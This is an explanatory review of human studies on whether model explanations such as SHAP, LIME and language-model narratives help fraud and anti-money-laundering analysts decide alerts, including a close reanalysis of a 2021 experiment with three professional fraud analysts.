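# Do model explanations help fraud and money-laundering analysts decide? The human studies

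## The analyst's decision and what the model shows

Banks, payment companies and online shops use machine-learning models to look for fraud and for money laundering, which means passing criminal money through accounts until its origin is hard to trace. For each payment or customer, the model computes a score that estimates how likely the case is to be fraud or laundering. Some scores, and some breaches of fixed rules, produce an alert, and a human analyst then decides whether to approve, decline, escalate, close or report the case. That outcome is called the alert's disposition. Many systems also show the analyst an explanation, which here means any display intended to show why the model gave that score. The question is whether analysts decide better with the explanation than without it.

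Nobody has shown that explanations help analysts decide payment fraud cases. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional fraud analysts review real transactions. The analysts were somewhat more accurate with explanations than with the model's score alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, tested the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They found no reliable gain in accuracy, though the analysts reported clearly higher confidence with two of the three explanation methods. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (XAI is short for explainable AI), tested eight variants of one method on 37 people, some of them professional fraud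 analysts. No variant improved accuracy, and several raised confidence. These studies included too few professionals to rule out a modest benefit.

### From score to disposition

Suppose someone orders a $640 phone from a large online retailer and pays by card. The retailer's fraud model scores the payment before the sale goes through. At the company that Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with, software automatically approves payments with low scores and declines those with very high ones. An analyst reviews most of the payments in between, in the review band (500 to 617 on a scale of 0 to 1,000), where the score is least conclusive.

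The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the order, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, which brings in revenue but may let a thief have the phone; decline it, which stops a thief but may turn away a real customer; or escalate it to a senior colleague, who does more research or asks the customer whether the purchase is theirs. Decisions took an average of 51 to 79 seconds in that experiment, depending on what the screen showed, and 43 to 60 seconds in the one by Jesus and colleagues.

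If the analyst approves a fraudulent payment, the card's real owner disputes the charge and gets the money back, a reversal known as a chargeback. The shop loses the phone and also pays a surcharge to the card processor. Missed fraud therefore tends to come to light. Wrongly declined payments are harder to detect, because the genuine customer may use another card or go to another shop, and there is no charge to dispute. Chargebacks therefore record only one kind of error, but researchers can still grade decisions against them.

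Analysts handle laundering alerts more slowly. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, customers whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and send them on. Each week the model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, but the analysts have time to investigate only about 100. The bank set the alert threshold at 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1, partly to keep the number of alerts within that capacity. For each alert, software picks out the ten input fields that most affected the score, and a language model turns them into a short narrative of red flags and reasons. The analyst reads it, judges whether the alert is plausible, investigates, and either confirms the customer as a mule or clears them.

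What may follow is a report to the authorities. In the United States the report goes to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, and the bank must file within 30 days of first detecting the activity. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) divides the work into six stages:

1. The bank runs a monitoring system.
2. Staff review each alert to weed out false ones.
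3. They gather information and turn the remaining alerts into cases.
4. A reviewer decides whether the case calls for a report.
5. If it does not, staff document why.
6. If it does, they write the report, file it and store a copy.

Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. FinCEN estimated 20 minutes for considering whether a new case merits a report and 25 minutes for documenting a decision not to file, but left out the first three stages for lack of data. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), an advocacy group for large banks, surveyed 15 of its members and calculated 21.41 hours per report filed, against a FinCEN figure of 1.98. The Institute divided the hours that alert and case staff worked in a year by the number of reports filed, so its figure includes time spent on alerts that led to no report. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the time spent on any one case, and the Institute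 was arguing that FinCEN understated the burden. Even so, FinCEN's 20 minutes, which covers only one of six stages, is many times longer than the time spent on a card payment.

The larger difference is that the bank may never learn whether the customer really was laundering money. FinCEN's outline ends with storing a copy of the report and has no stage for reporting the outcome back. The investigator (the usual name for an analyst in laundering work) decides only whether the activity is suspicious enough that the bank must report it. OCBC has some outside evidence, because some of the labels used to train its model come from police seizure orders, but the rest come from the analysts' own verdicts. If a persuasive narrative leads an analyst to confirm an innocent customer as suspicious, the mistake is recorded as a success and may be used to train the next version of the model. The lack of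 confirmed outcomes is probably one reason why the experiments with professionals described above are about card payments.

### What can be on the screen

The analyst always sees the case data and usually sees the score. Some systems also suggest a disposition. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (AML stands for anti-money-laundering, LLMs for large language models), Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) propose a display for laundering alerts that opens with a recommendation to dismiss, monitor or escalate, along with a measure of confidence. A written rationale citing the evidence follows, then next steps such as widening the period under review. They tested the design on synthetic data, without any bank's investigators.

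It is easier to tell whether an analyst followed the model when it suggests a disposition than when it gives a score. An analyst who sees "escalate" and escalates has clearly followed the model. But an analyst who sees a score of 560 out of 1,000 and declines may or may not have followed it, because a score in the middle of the range is hardly a suggestion.

The explanation may be a chart, a list or a narrative. OCBC's first version used charts, which its analysts found slow to read. A bar might be labelled "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", where the narrative now has "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that goes further and writes the first draft of the compliance narrative, which the investigator then edits and validates.

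### A feature attribution, worked through

In all three fraud experiments the explanation was a feature attribution, a list of input fields showing how much each one raised or lowered the score. In the phone order example, the average payment might score 300 and this one 560. The numbers below are invented.

| Input field | Effect on the score |
|---|---:|
| Average score | 300 |
| Shipping address not used before | +120 |
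| Internet connection and billing address in different countries | +110 |
| Four payment attempts in the past hour | +85 |
| Account three years old | −70 |
| Order value of $640 | +55 |
| Email address unchanged since the account opened | −30 |
| All other fields together | −10 |
| **This payment's score** | **560** |

The positive entries add up to 370 points and the negative ones to 110. The difference is 260, which is the distance from 300 to 560. Jesus and colleagues showed their analysts the six largest entries, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green. The model had 111 fields available, so most were not shown.

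The table explains the model's score but adds no independent evidence about whether the payment is fraudulent. If the customer moved house last week, "+120 for a new shipping address" correctly describes how the model works, but it is a bad reason to decline the sale.

Several methods can produce such a list for a model that somebody has already built. SHAP, the best known, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The idea is to reveal the fields one at a time, note how far the expected score moves as each one arrives, and average those movements over every possible order of arrival. In symbols, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues give it, the share of field *i* is

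$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all *d* fields, *S* is a group of fields already revealed, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only those are known.

Suppose there are only two fields, the address and the connection. The expected score is 300 with neither known, 400 with only the address known, 350 with only the connection known, and 560 with both known. The address adds 100 if it comes first and 210 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 155. The connection adds 50 or 160, so its share is 105. The two shares add up to 260, the difference between 300 and 560. The shares always add up to the full difference, however many fields there are.

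LIME makes thousands of randomly altered copies of the payment (5,000 in the 2021 experiment) and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, with the copies most like the original counting most. The weights in that sum become the entries in the list. Because the copies are random, a second run can give a different list. The entries also need not add up to the model's actual score.

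TreeInterpreter works only on models made of decision trees, such as the retailer's. A decision tree sorts payments through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer narrows the group of payments on the same branch, which changes the group's average score, and TreeInterpreter credits that change to the field in the question. It does this for the payment's path through every tree, then averages the credits across the trees. Added to the starting average, these credits equal the model's score for the payment.

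The three methods compute different quantities. SHAP averages over all orders of the fields, TreeInterpreter uses the one order in which each tree splits on them, and LIME approximates the model in the neighbourhood of the payment. SHAP's result also depends on what replaces a field that has not yet been revealed. Jesus and colleagues compared the six-field lists that their analysts saw. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their fields on average, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%. LIME's most common field appeared in 89.7% of the transactions, while TreeInterpreter's appeared in 45.3%. An analyst could thus see largely different reasons for the same score from the same model, depending on which method an engineer had picked. Explanation methods also disagree outside fraud detection. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the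 data scientists interviewed had met such conflicts in their daily work.

### Relying on the model too much or too little

Overreliance means following the model's suggestion when it is wrong. Suppose the buyer of the phone did move house, and a note on the account records the change of address. An analyst who declines the payment because of the score and the red entries has over-relied on the model.

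Underreliance is the opposite error, in which the analyst rejects a correct suggestion. Suppose a thief has now taken over the account. The score and the four rapid payment attempts both correctly suggest fraud, but the analyst has been dismissing false alarms all morning, trusts the account because it is three years old, and approves the payment.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst who has seen fifty sensible scores in a row and no longer opens the order history before declining shows automation bias, even if every score that day is correct. Sooner or later the habit leads to overreliance, where the analyst follows a wrong score. Writers sometimes conflate the two terms or define them differently. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, for example, warn of automation bias because confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. That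 is a reason for worry, but it doesn't measure how often people followed wrong scores.

Anchoring occurs when a number or suggestion that someone sees first influences their later judgement. For example, two analysts might look at the same phone order, placed from a country other than the one on the bill. The analyst who has just read the score of 560 thinks of a thief abroad, while the one who has seen no score thinks of a customer on holiday. Careful checking does not necessarily prevent this, because the first analyst may check every field on the screen and still interpret each one in light of the score.

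### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a classification of tests that most later work in this area uses. The least demanding tests, which they call functionally-grounded evaluation, involve no people. Researchers pick a measurable property that a good explanation should have and compute it. They might delete the fields the attribution ranks highest and see how quickly the model's output becomes uncertain, or count the fields that account for most of the attribution. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

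Human-grounded evaluation asks people, often laypeople, to do a simplified task. A researcher could show students the attribution for the phone order and ask them to guess the model's score, which is called forward simulation, or show them two explanations and ask which is better. Participants are easy to find and the conditions are easy to control, but fraud analysts don't guess model scores as part of their job. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real task.

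Application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, tests an explanation in the job it is meant to support. For fraud analysts, this means measuring their errors and time as they approve and decline real payments. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include experts doing a shortened version of their own task at this level. They ask for a comparison with how much an explanation written by a human colleague would help, which none of the three fraud experiments made.

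Such tests are rare, mostly because they take analysts away from their regular work. Jesus and colleagues chose 200 transactions for each of their first two conditions partly because the analysts had limited time.

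## How an explanation could help or mislead an analyst, and how to measure which

In the phone order example, which scored 560, the top reason listed is a shipping address that is new to the account. The screen holds more data than an analyst can study in a minute, so starting with the address saves time if it really is the suspicious part. The analyst can then check the reason against the case, and may find a note of the buyer's house move that explains the new address. An analyst can also recognize some bad reasons without checking the case. If the top reason were the browser's language setting, an experienced analyst might decide that the model had picked up a meaningless pattern and disregard the score.

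But the software lists reasons for wrong scores too, and a wrong score with six reasons may be more convincing than a wrong score alone. Reading the list also takes time. An analyst who needs 60 seconds per order and spends another ten reading the list gets through 51 orders an hour instead of 60. Some of that time is wasted because the list repeats what the analyst can already see, such as that the two addresses differ.

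People may not notice when an explanation has misled them. *Are model explanations useful in practice* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which people matched documents, as a stand-in for assigning papers to peer reviewers. Some participants saw passages highlighted by standard explanation methods. Most of them thought the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than participants who saw only the model's score.

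### No new facts about the case

Software calculates an explanation from the case data and the model. It does not phone the customer or visit the address. An analyst who had all the case data, and could draw every correct conclusion from them, would therefore learn nothing from the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a version of this. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of data, model output and explanation goes with each outcome, and who always takes the action with the best expected result. If *X* is the case data, *Ŷ* the model's output, *Z* the explanation and *R* the best expected result, then

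$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The explanation *Z* is a function of the data *X* and the model's output *Ŷ*, so each combination of data and output has only one possible explanation. Seeing it cannot change the probability of fraud given that data and output, so it cannot change the best action.

Explanations can still be useful. By the same reasoning, the ideal decision-maker has no use for the score either, provided the case data include everything the model used, yet real people often do better with a score. The theorem does show that explanations can help only because people have limits the ideal decision-maker doesn't. One benefit is saved effort, since nobody can weigh 111 fields in a minute and a list of six may be a fair substitute. The other is a warning that the score may be wrong. An analyst who knows about the house move and sees that the score depends heavily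 on the new address has a reason for doubt that they would not have from the number 560 alone.

An explanation gives an analyst new facts about a case only when it includes data that the analyst's screen leaves out. For example, the payment company Stripe uses thousands of input fields, according to a talk published by InfoQ, such as the number of declined payments on a card in the past day. An analyst whose screen omits that number would learn it from a list of reasons that includes it. But displaying the number would help just as much, so this is an argument for showing more data, not necessarily for explaining the score. A language model that writes a narrative may add general knowledge about laundering, or introduce a mistake, but it has no further data about the customer.

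An explanation may help for reasons other than what it conveys about the model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words LIME picked out raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely. An explanation can also be deliberately built around what the person is missing. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a variant of SHAP that shows which fields make the model's output a useful addition to the person's own judgement. People who saw this alongside ordinary SHAP improved more than people who saw ordinary SHAP alone or no explanation.

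Attributions can warn a fraud analyst of a false alarm only if they look different from attributions for real fraud. With SHAP, the attributions for a false alarm and a real fraud that both score 560 add up to the same total, so only the mix of fields can differ. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, a study of 284,807 card payments in a public dataset, compared how concentrated the attributions were in a few fields. The top three fields made up about 54% of the total attribution for real frauds and about 55% for false alarms. This is limited evidence that the attributions look alike, because two equally concentrated lists can name quite different fields, and an analyst might recognise one of them as foolish. The result does count against simple rules such as trusting a score that rests on a few strong reasons.

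### Can the analyst check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make the model's answer easy to verify. Their best example is a maze, where the model's answer is that there is a way through and its explanation is a line drawn along the path. Following the line is much quicker than solving the maze. If the line gets through without crossing a wall, the answer is right. If it crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but there may still be another way through.

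A feature attribution gives the analyst no such line to follow. The analyst can confirm that the address is new, that the connection comes from another country and that there were four attempts in an hour, and still not know whether the buyer is a thief. Fok and Weld point out that a model can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one. It might flag an honest customer who has just moved house, or flag a real thief's order mainly because of the browser's language setting. In the second case, an analyst who rejects the score along with the reason will approve a fraud. Exposing a bad reason therefore sometimes leads to the wrong decision, and even when it doesn't, the analyst still has to work out the case from scratch.

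Their evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, sorted by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five where it did, person and model together beat either one alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but they performed just as well without explanations. Those 21 include the 2021 fraud-detection experiment by Jesus and colleagues. Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, so the table illustrates their theory but is a weak test of it. Beating both the person and the model is also a demanding standard, since an explanation could make analysts somewhat better without meeting it.

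More recent experiments fit the theory only in part. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people visual puzzles and verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. On the puzzles, people did no better with a language model's answer and explanation than with its answer alone. On the logic questions, they got 72.5% right with the answer and explanation and 48.5% with the answer alone, although the model was right on only 60%. One would expect this if readers can check a verbal argument step by step. But people got only 55.5% right with explanations written by human experts, which should be at least as easy to check. Each group had only 20 people.

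Guo, Ustun and Hullman think that Fok and Weld's requirement is too strict. In their view, an explanation can help without confirming the answer if it leads people to make better use of what they already know. Even a plain statement of how often the model is right could do that. This view is more hopeful for fraud analysts. An analyst can't verify fraud from "new shipping address", but the entry may prompt them to open the account notes and see that the customer has moved house. Only an experiment can show whether analysts under time pressure do this or simply take the red entry as confirmation.

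### Why accuracy can hide overreliance

Suppose a model suggests approving or declining each of 100 alerts, and is right on 70 of them. The analysts review the alerts without explanations, and a comparable 100 with them. These numbers are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct suggestions followed (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected (of 30) | 15 | 8 |
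| **Correct decisions (of 100)** | **71** | **71** |
| Underreliance: correct suggestions rejected | 14 of 70 (20%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Overreliance: wrong suggestions followed | 15 of 30 (50%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |

With explanations, the analysts get seven more alerts right when the model is right and seven more wrong when it is wrong, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would show no effect. But the analysts are now much worse at catching the model's mistakes, which is usually why they are there. The shop may also be worse off if the seven new errors let phones be stolen and the seven that disappeared were small orders wrongly declined.

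Accuracy can even rise while people get no better at telling good suggestions from bad. If people follow every kind of suggestion more often by the same amount *d*, and the model is right in a share *p* of cases, accuracy changes by

$$p\,d-(1-p)\,d=(2p-1)\,d$$

An analyst who follows a model 10 percentage points more often gains 4 percentage points of accuracy if the model is right 70% of the time, but nothing if it is right half the time.

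Something close to this happened in an experiment on used cars. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from a model that was right on 75% of the cars. Written explanations raised accuracy slightly. With them, people followed correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, against 69.9% without), but were no better at rejecting wrong advice (37.7% against 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance). No group got more than 67% of the cars right, so every group would have done better on average by always agreeing with the model.

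These separate counts are needed because the same overall rate of following can lead to very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Every decision is correct if the person rejects exactly the wrong suggestions, but only a third are correct if all the rejected suggestions were right.

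Analysts can also agree with the model without being influenced by it. The analysts in the table followed 22 wrong suggestions, but they might have made the same mistake on 12 of them without any model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. Some researchers therefore ask for a decision before showing the model's suggestion, and count only the cases where the two differ. They then calculate how often people abandon a wrong decision for correct advice, and how often they keep a correct decision against wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured reliance in enough detail to separate good reliance from bad. Ten used the simple count, ten compared first and final decisions in this way, and two used a related method based on odds. In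 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices.

An analyst can overrely on advice in this sense without being at fault. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical data and identical advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the advice counts as correct for one and as overreliance for the other, though no one could have told them apart. The same is true of two identical phone orders when one is from a thief. The overreliance rate is therefore best used to compare conditions, not to judge single decisions.

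Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two problems that the raw rates mix together. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the model when the person's own answer would have been different:

$$\gamma=\Pr\left[a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}\right]$$

Here *a* is the final decision, *y^AI* the model's recommendation and *y^H* the person's own. People can lose accuracy or money because γ is too high or too low overall, or because they follow the model on the wrong cases, even if they follow it about as often as they should. An explanation that merely persuades can change how often people follow the model. To be useful as a warning, an explanation has to help people better choose the cases on which they follow the model.

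### Measuring the pull of the score

Anchoring is easiest to measure when people give a number. Ask an analyst how likely a payment is to be fraud, show the model's estimate, and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the model's estimate that the analyst moves:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{own first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{own first estimate}}$$

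If the analyst starts at 30%, the model's estimate is 80% and the analyst ends at 60%, the analyst has moved 30 of a possible 50 points, a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means the analyst adopted its estimate. A choice between approving and declining has no distance to measure, so researchers count how often people switch to the model's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this as the "switch fraction".

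The formula breaks down when the analyst's first estimate equals the model's, because the denominator is zero, and small gaps between the two can produce extreme values. An analyst who starts at 78%, sees the model's 80% and ends at 84% gets a weight of 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) left out gaps of less than five units and forced the remaining values into the range from 0 to 1, which gave averages between 0.41 and 0.44. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stuck on Suggestions* that such trimming can mask how strong the anchoring is.

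A high weight on the model's estimate can be reasonable. If that estimate is as good as the analyst's and independent of it, moving about halfway towards it is sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, which suggests that people often give advice too little weight. People show the bias when they move as far towards wrong advice as towards right advice. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a model's estimate. In about 7% of cases, the experts gave up a correct first judgement for the model's wrong one.

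Asking for a first estimate also changes the effect that the researcher wants to measure. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites two studies in which people followed recommendations more when they saw them at the start than when they saw them after making a provisional judgement. Fraud analysts normally see the score at the start, so a before-and-after study may understate how much it influences them in their daily work.

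Researchers could instead vary the displayed score at random. Half the analysts might see a given payment with a score of 520 and half with 600, with everything else the same. If the second group declines it more often, the score caused the difference. The classic experiments on anchoring used meaningless numbers. *Are AI Decision Models Biased* (2026) describes one in which legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a sentence, and their sentences moved towards the total. Fraud researchers could safely vary the scores on old payments, but not on live ones, and they would have to tell the analysts afterwards. To find out whether explanations strengthen the score's effect, they would need to run the test with and without explanations.

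### What a sound study needs

A study of explanations needs to include cases in which analysts see the model's score without an explanation. Otherwise, researchers may attribute the score's effect to the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues for lacking this comparison. Five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerous falls in patients' blood oxygen better when they had a model's risk estimate and a SHAP explanation than when they relied on their own knowledge. Nobody tested them with the estimate alone, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

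Researchers should randomize the order of the cases, because analysts learn as they go and also get tired. If they all see the score-only cases first, the effect of practice can look like a benefit of explanations. Researchers should also choose at random which payments come with an explanation, so that the easy ones don't end up mostly in one condition.

Studies need many analysts as well as many cases, and adding cases does not make up for having too few analysts. Suppose explanations help some analysts and hinder others, and the effect has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across analysts. With three analysts, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect extends about 12 points either side of the estimate, even if each analyst reviews a million payments. With 30 analysts, it extends about 2 points. Studies also need many cases because some are much harder than others. Mishra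 and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between cars, which were the cases in their study, and found that the cars differed far more. With 240 participants, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.7 points. No study of professional fraud analysts has had close to that many participants.

The share of fraud in the test should match the share in real work. It was 15% in the review band that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, whereas the 2021 experiment had used an even split. If an analyst catches 80% of frauds and wrongly declines 10% of legitimate payments, 89% of the analyst's declines are correct when half the payments are fraudulent, but only 59% are correct when 15% are fraudulent. People may also change their behaviour when warnings become common. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*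 (2025) includes a model that assumes judges respond less to risk scores as the share of high-risk scores rises.

Finally, researchers have to know which payments were fraudulent. Declined payments leave no chargeback to indicate fraud. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) reports that chargebacks for approved payments arrive about a month late, that cardholders overlook some frauds, and that some chargebacks have nothing to do with fraud.

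Counting every declined payment as fraud in a study that reuses old payments would reward analysts for repeating their predecessors' mistakes. An explanation that made them decline more often could then seem to make them more accurate. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated how the same practice affects models, using bank account applications. They set each model to flag what appeared to be 5% of legitimate applicants, and trained later models on the earlier ones' rejections as if all were fraud. By the last round, the true share of legitimate older applicants flagged had reached 30%.

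Using only payments that the company approved avoids false labels, but it leaves out the most suspicious ones, where an explanation might matter most. A better solution is to let through a small random sample of suspicious payments and see which turn out to be fraudulent. Manapat, in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, describes how Stripe adds randomness to its live decisions to evaluate its models, which allows some extra fraud. Even this would not produce reliable labels for laundering, because there is no cardholder to report it.

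## The first experiment with payment fraud analysts (2021)

Jesus and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, wanted to measure how each layer of information on the screen changes an analyst's decisions. They tested a model that a large online retailer was already using. It was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The three analysts were experienced users of the system. The researchers expected the model's score to improve the analysts' performance, explanations to improve it further, and both to make the analysts agree more. The score made the analysts faster but less accurate than with the payment data alone. Explanations seemed to recover part of the lost accuracy, though the evidence is weak.

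### Three stages in a fixed order

The researchers drew 1,300 payments from November 2019, chosen so that about half were fraudulent. All came from the review band and had a label recording whether they had turned out to be fraud. The analysts had to approve or decline each payment and, unlike in their normal work, could not escalate it.

In the first stage, the analysts saw 200 payments with only the transaction details and history, such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the last transaction. In the second, they saw another 200 with the model's score as well. In the third, they saw 900 with an explanation added to the details and score. The explanations came from SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME, for 300 payments each. The analysts shared the work equally, so each reviewed 100 payments per method. All three analysts went through the stages in the same order because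 the researchers wanted them to get used to each new kind of information gradually.

The researchers chose 300 payments per method after seeing the results of the first two stages. They calculated that this number would give them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points. That is a large effect to plan for, and the differences they later found between explanations and the score alone were at most about half that size.

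The explanation appeared in a small panel, with the largest of its six contributions at the top. Software replaced field names with ordinary descriptions and converted values into readable units, for example from seconds to days. All three methods used the same layout and colours, so that analysts would react to which fields each method listed and not to how it looked.

After each explained payment, the analysts rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation covered all the relevant information, that it helped them decide faster, and that it was useful for the decision. The first two stages had no questionnaire, so the ratings can show which method the analysts preferred, but not whether they preferred having an explanation to having none. About an eighth of the payments in each sample went to all three analysts, to measure how often they agreed.

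### Accuracy close to a coin toss

| What the analyst saw | Payments | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean time | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
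| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

Recall here is the share of frauds that the analysts declined, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that they declined. When half the payments are fraudulent, accuracy depends on these two rates alone:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{recall}+(1-\text{false positive rate})}{2}$$

An analyst who declines the same share of frauds as of legitimate payments will be 50% accurate, whatever that share is. Tossing a coin or approving every payment therefore gives 50%. With the score on screen, the analysts were 51% accurate, because they declined 25% of the frauds and only slightly fewer of the legitimate payments, about 20%.

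These were hard cases, since the retailer's software had already dealt with the easy ones. With the data alone, the analysts let through almost two-thirds of the frauds. They may also have expected too little fraud. Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, but the analysts approved at least three-quarters of the payments in every condition. Only about 15% of payments in the retailer's real review band are fraudulent, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect less fraud could do worse on an evenly split sample.

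The even split also affects which condition ranks first. If 15% of the payments had been fraudulent and the analysts had kept the same recall and false positive rate, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and between 78% and 80% with explanations. Explanations would come out ahead because analysts who had them wrongly declined fewer legitimate payments, which would now make up most of the sample. Analysts might behave differently with a different mix, so these figures are rough. But the paper's main finding, that analysts decide best without help from the model, holds at a share of fraud they would not see at work. The score alone does worse than data only with either mix, because analysts who had it caught fewer frauds and declined more legitimate payments.

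### Which differences passed the tests

The researchers counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.10. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Most studies use the stricter limit of 0.05.

The clearest effect was on speed. The score cut the average decision time by 15 seconds, or a quarter (p < 0.01). Analysts were also significantly faster with each kind of explanation than with data only. Among the three explanation methods, they were faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME (p < 0.01) or SHAP (p = 0.091).

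Only one difference in accuracy met the study's threshold for statistical significance. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 51.0% when analysts saw the score, with p = 0.08, which would not have been significant at the 0.05 level. A simple test on the same counts gives p of about 0.03, so the 0.08 probably includes the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons.

Part of that drop comes from the mix of payments rather than the score. The percentages in the table imply that 92 of the 200 data-only payments were fraudulent, against 104 of the 196 decisions that seem to have counted in the score condition. People who approve most payments will get more of them right in a sample with less fraud. If half the payments in both samples had been fraudulent, the drop would have been about 7 points instead of 11. A simple test on this smaller difference gives a p-value of about 0.08 before any correction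 for multiple comparisons and would probably fail after it, so the evidence for the finding people remember from this experiment is weaker than it looks.

Most banks and retailers will show analysts the model's score anyway, so the more relevant question for them is how much explanations add to it. Compared with the score alone, accuracy was 5.5 percentage points higher with TreeInterpreter, 7.6 with LIME and 8.7 with SHAP, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate payments wrongly declined, was lower with every explanation method than without one, but neither these decreases nor the changes in recall were significant.

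The study was too small to show whether explanations improve accuracy. If an explanation added 7 points, a comparison with the 200 score-only payments would have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it, even at the lenient 10% significance threshold. For SHAP, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 18 points, so the benefit could be large or nonexistent. Even that interval overstates the precision, because it treats every decision as independent. In the 2021 paper, Jesus and colleagues state that the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote, incorrectly, that the paper had attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to explanations.

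In a few places the paper's text does not match its numbers. It says decision times were longer with all three explanation methods than with the score alone, but the average was 43.0 seconds with TreeInterpreter and 44.6 with the score alone. This makes little practical difference, because none of the three differences was significant. For the speed-up over data only, the paper reports the smallest p-value for LIME (0.0001) and the largest for TreeInterpreter (0.09), although analysts were slowest with LIME and fastest with TreeInterpreter. Perhaps the two names were swapped. The paper also concludes that analysts decided significantly better with data only than with the conditions that included model information, but its tests support this only for the score alone, not for the score with explanations.

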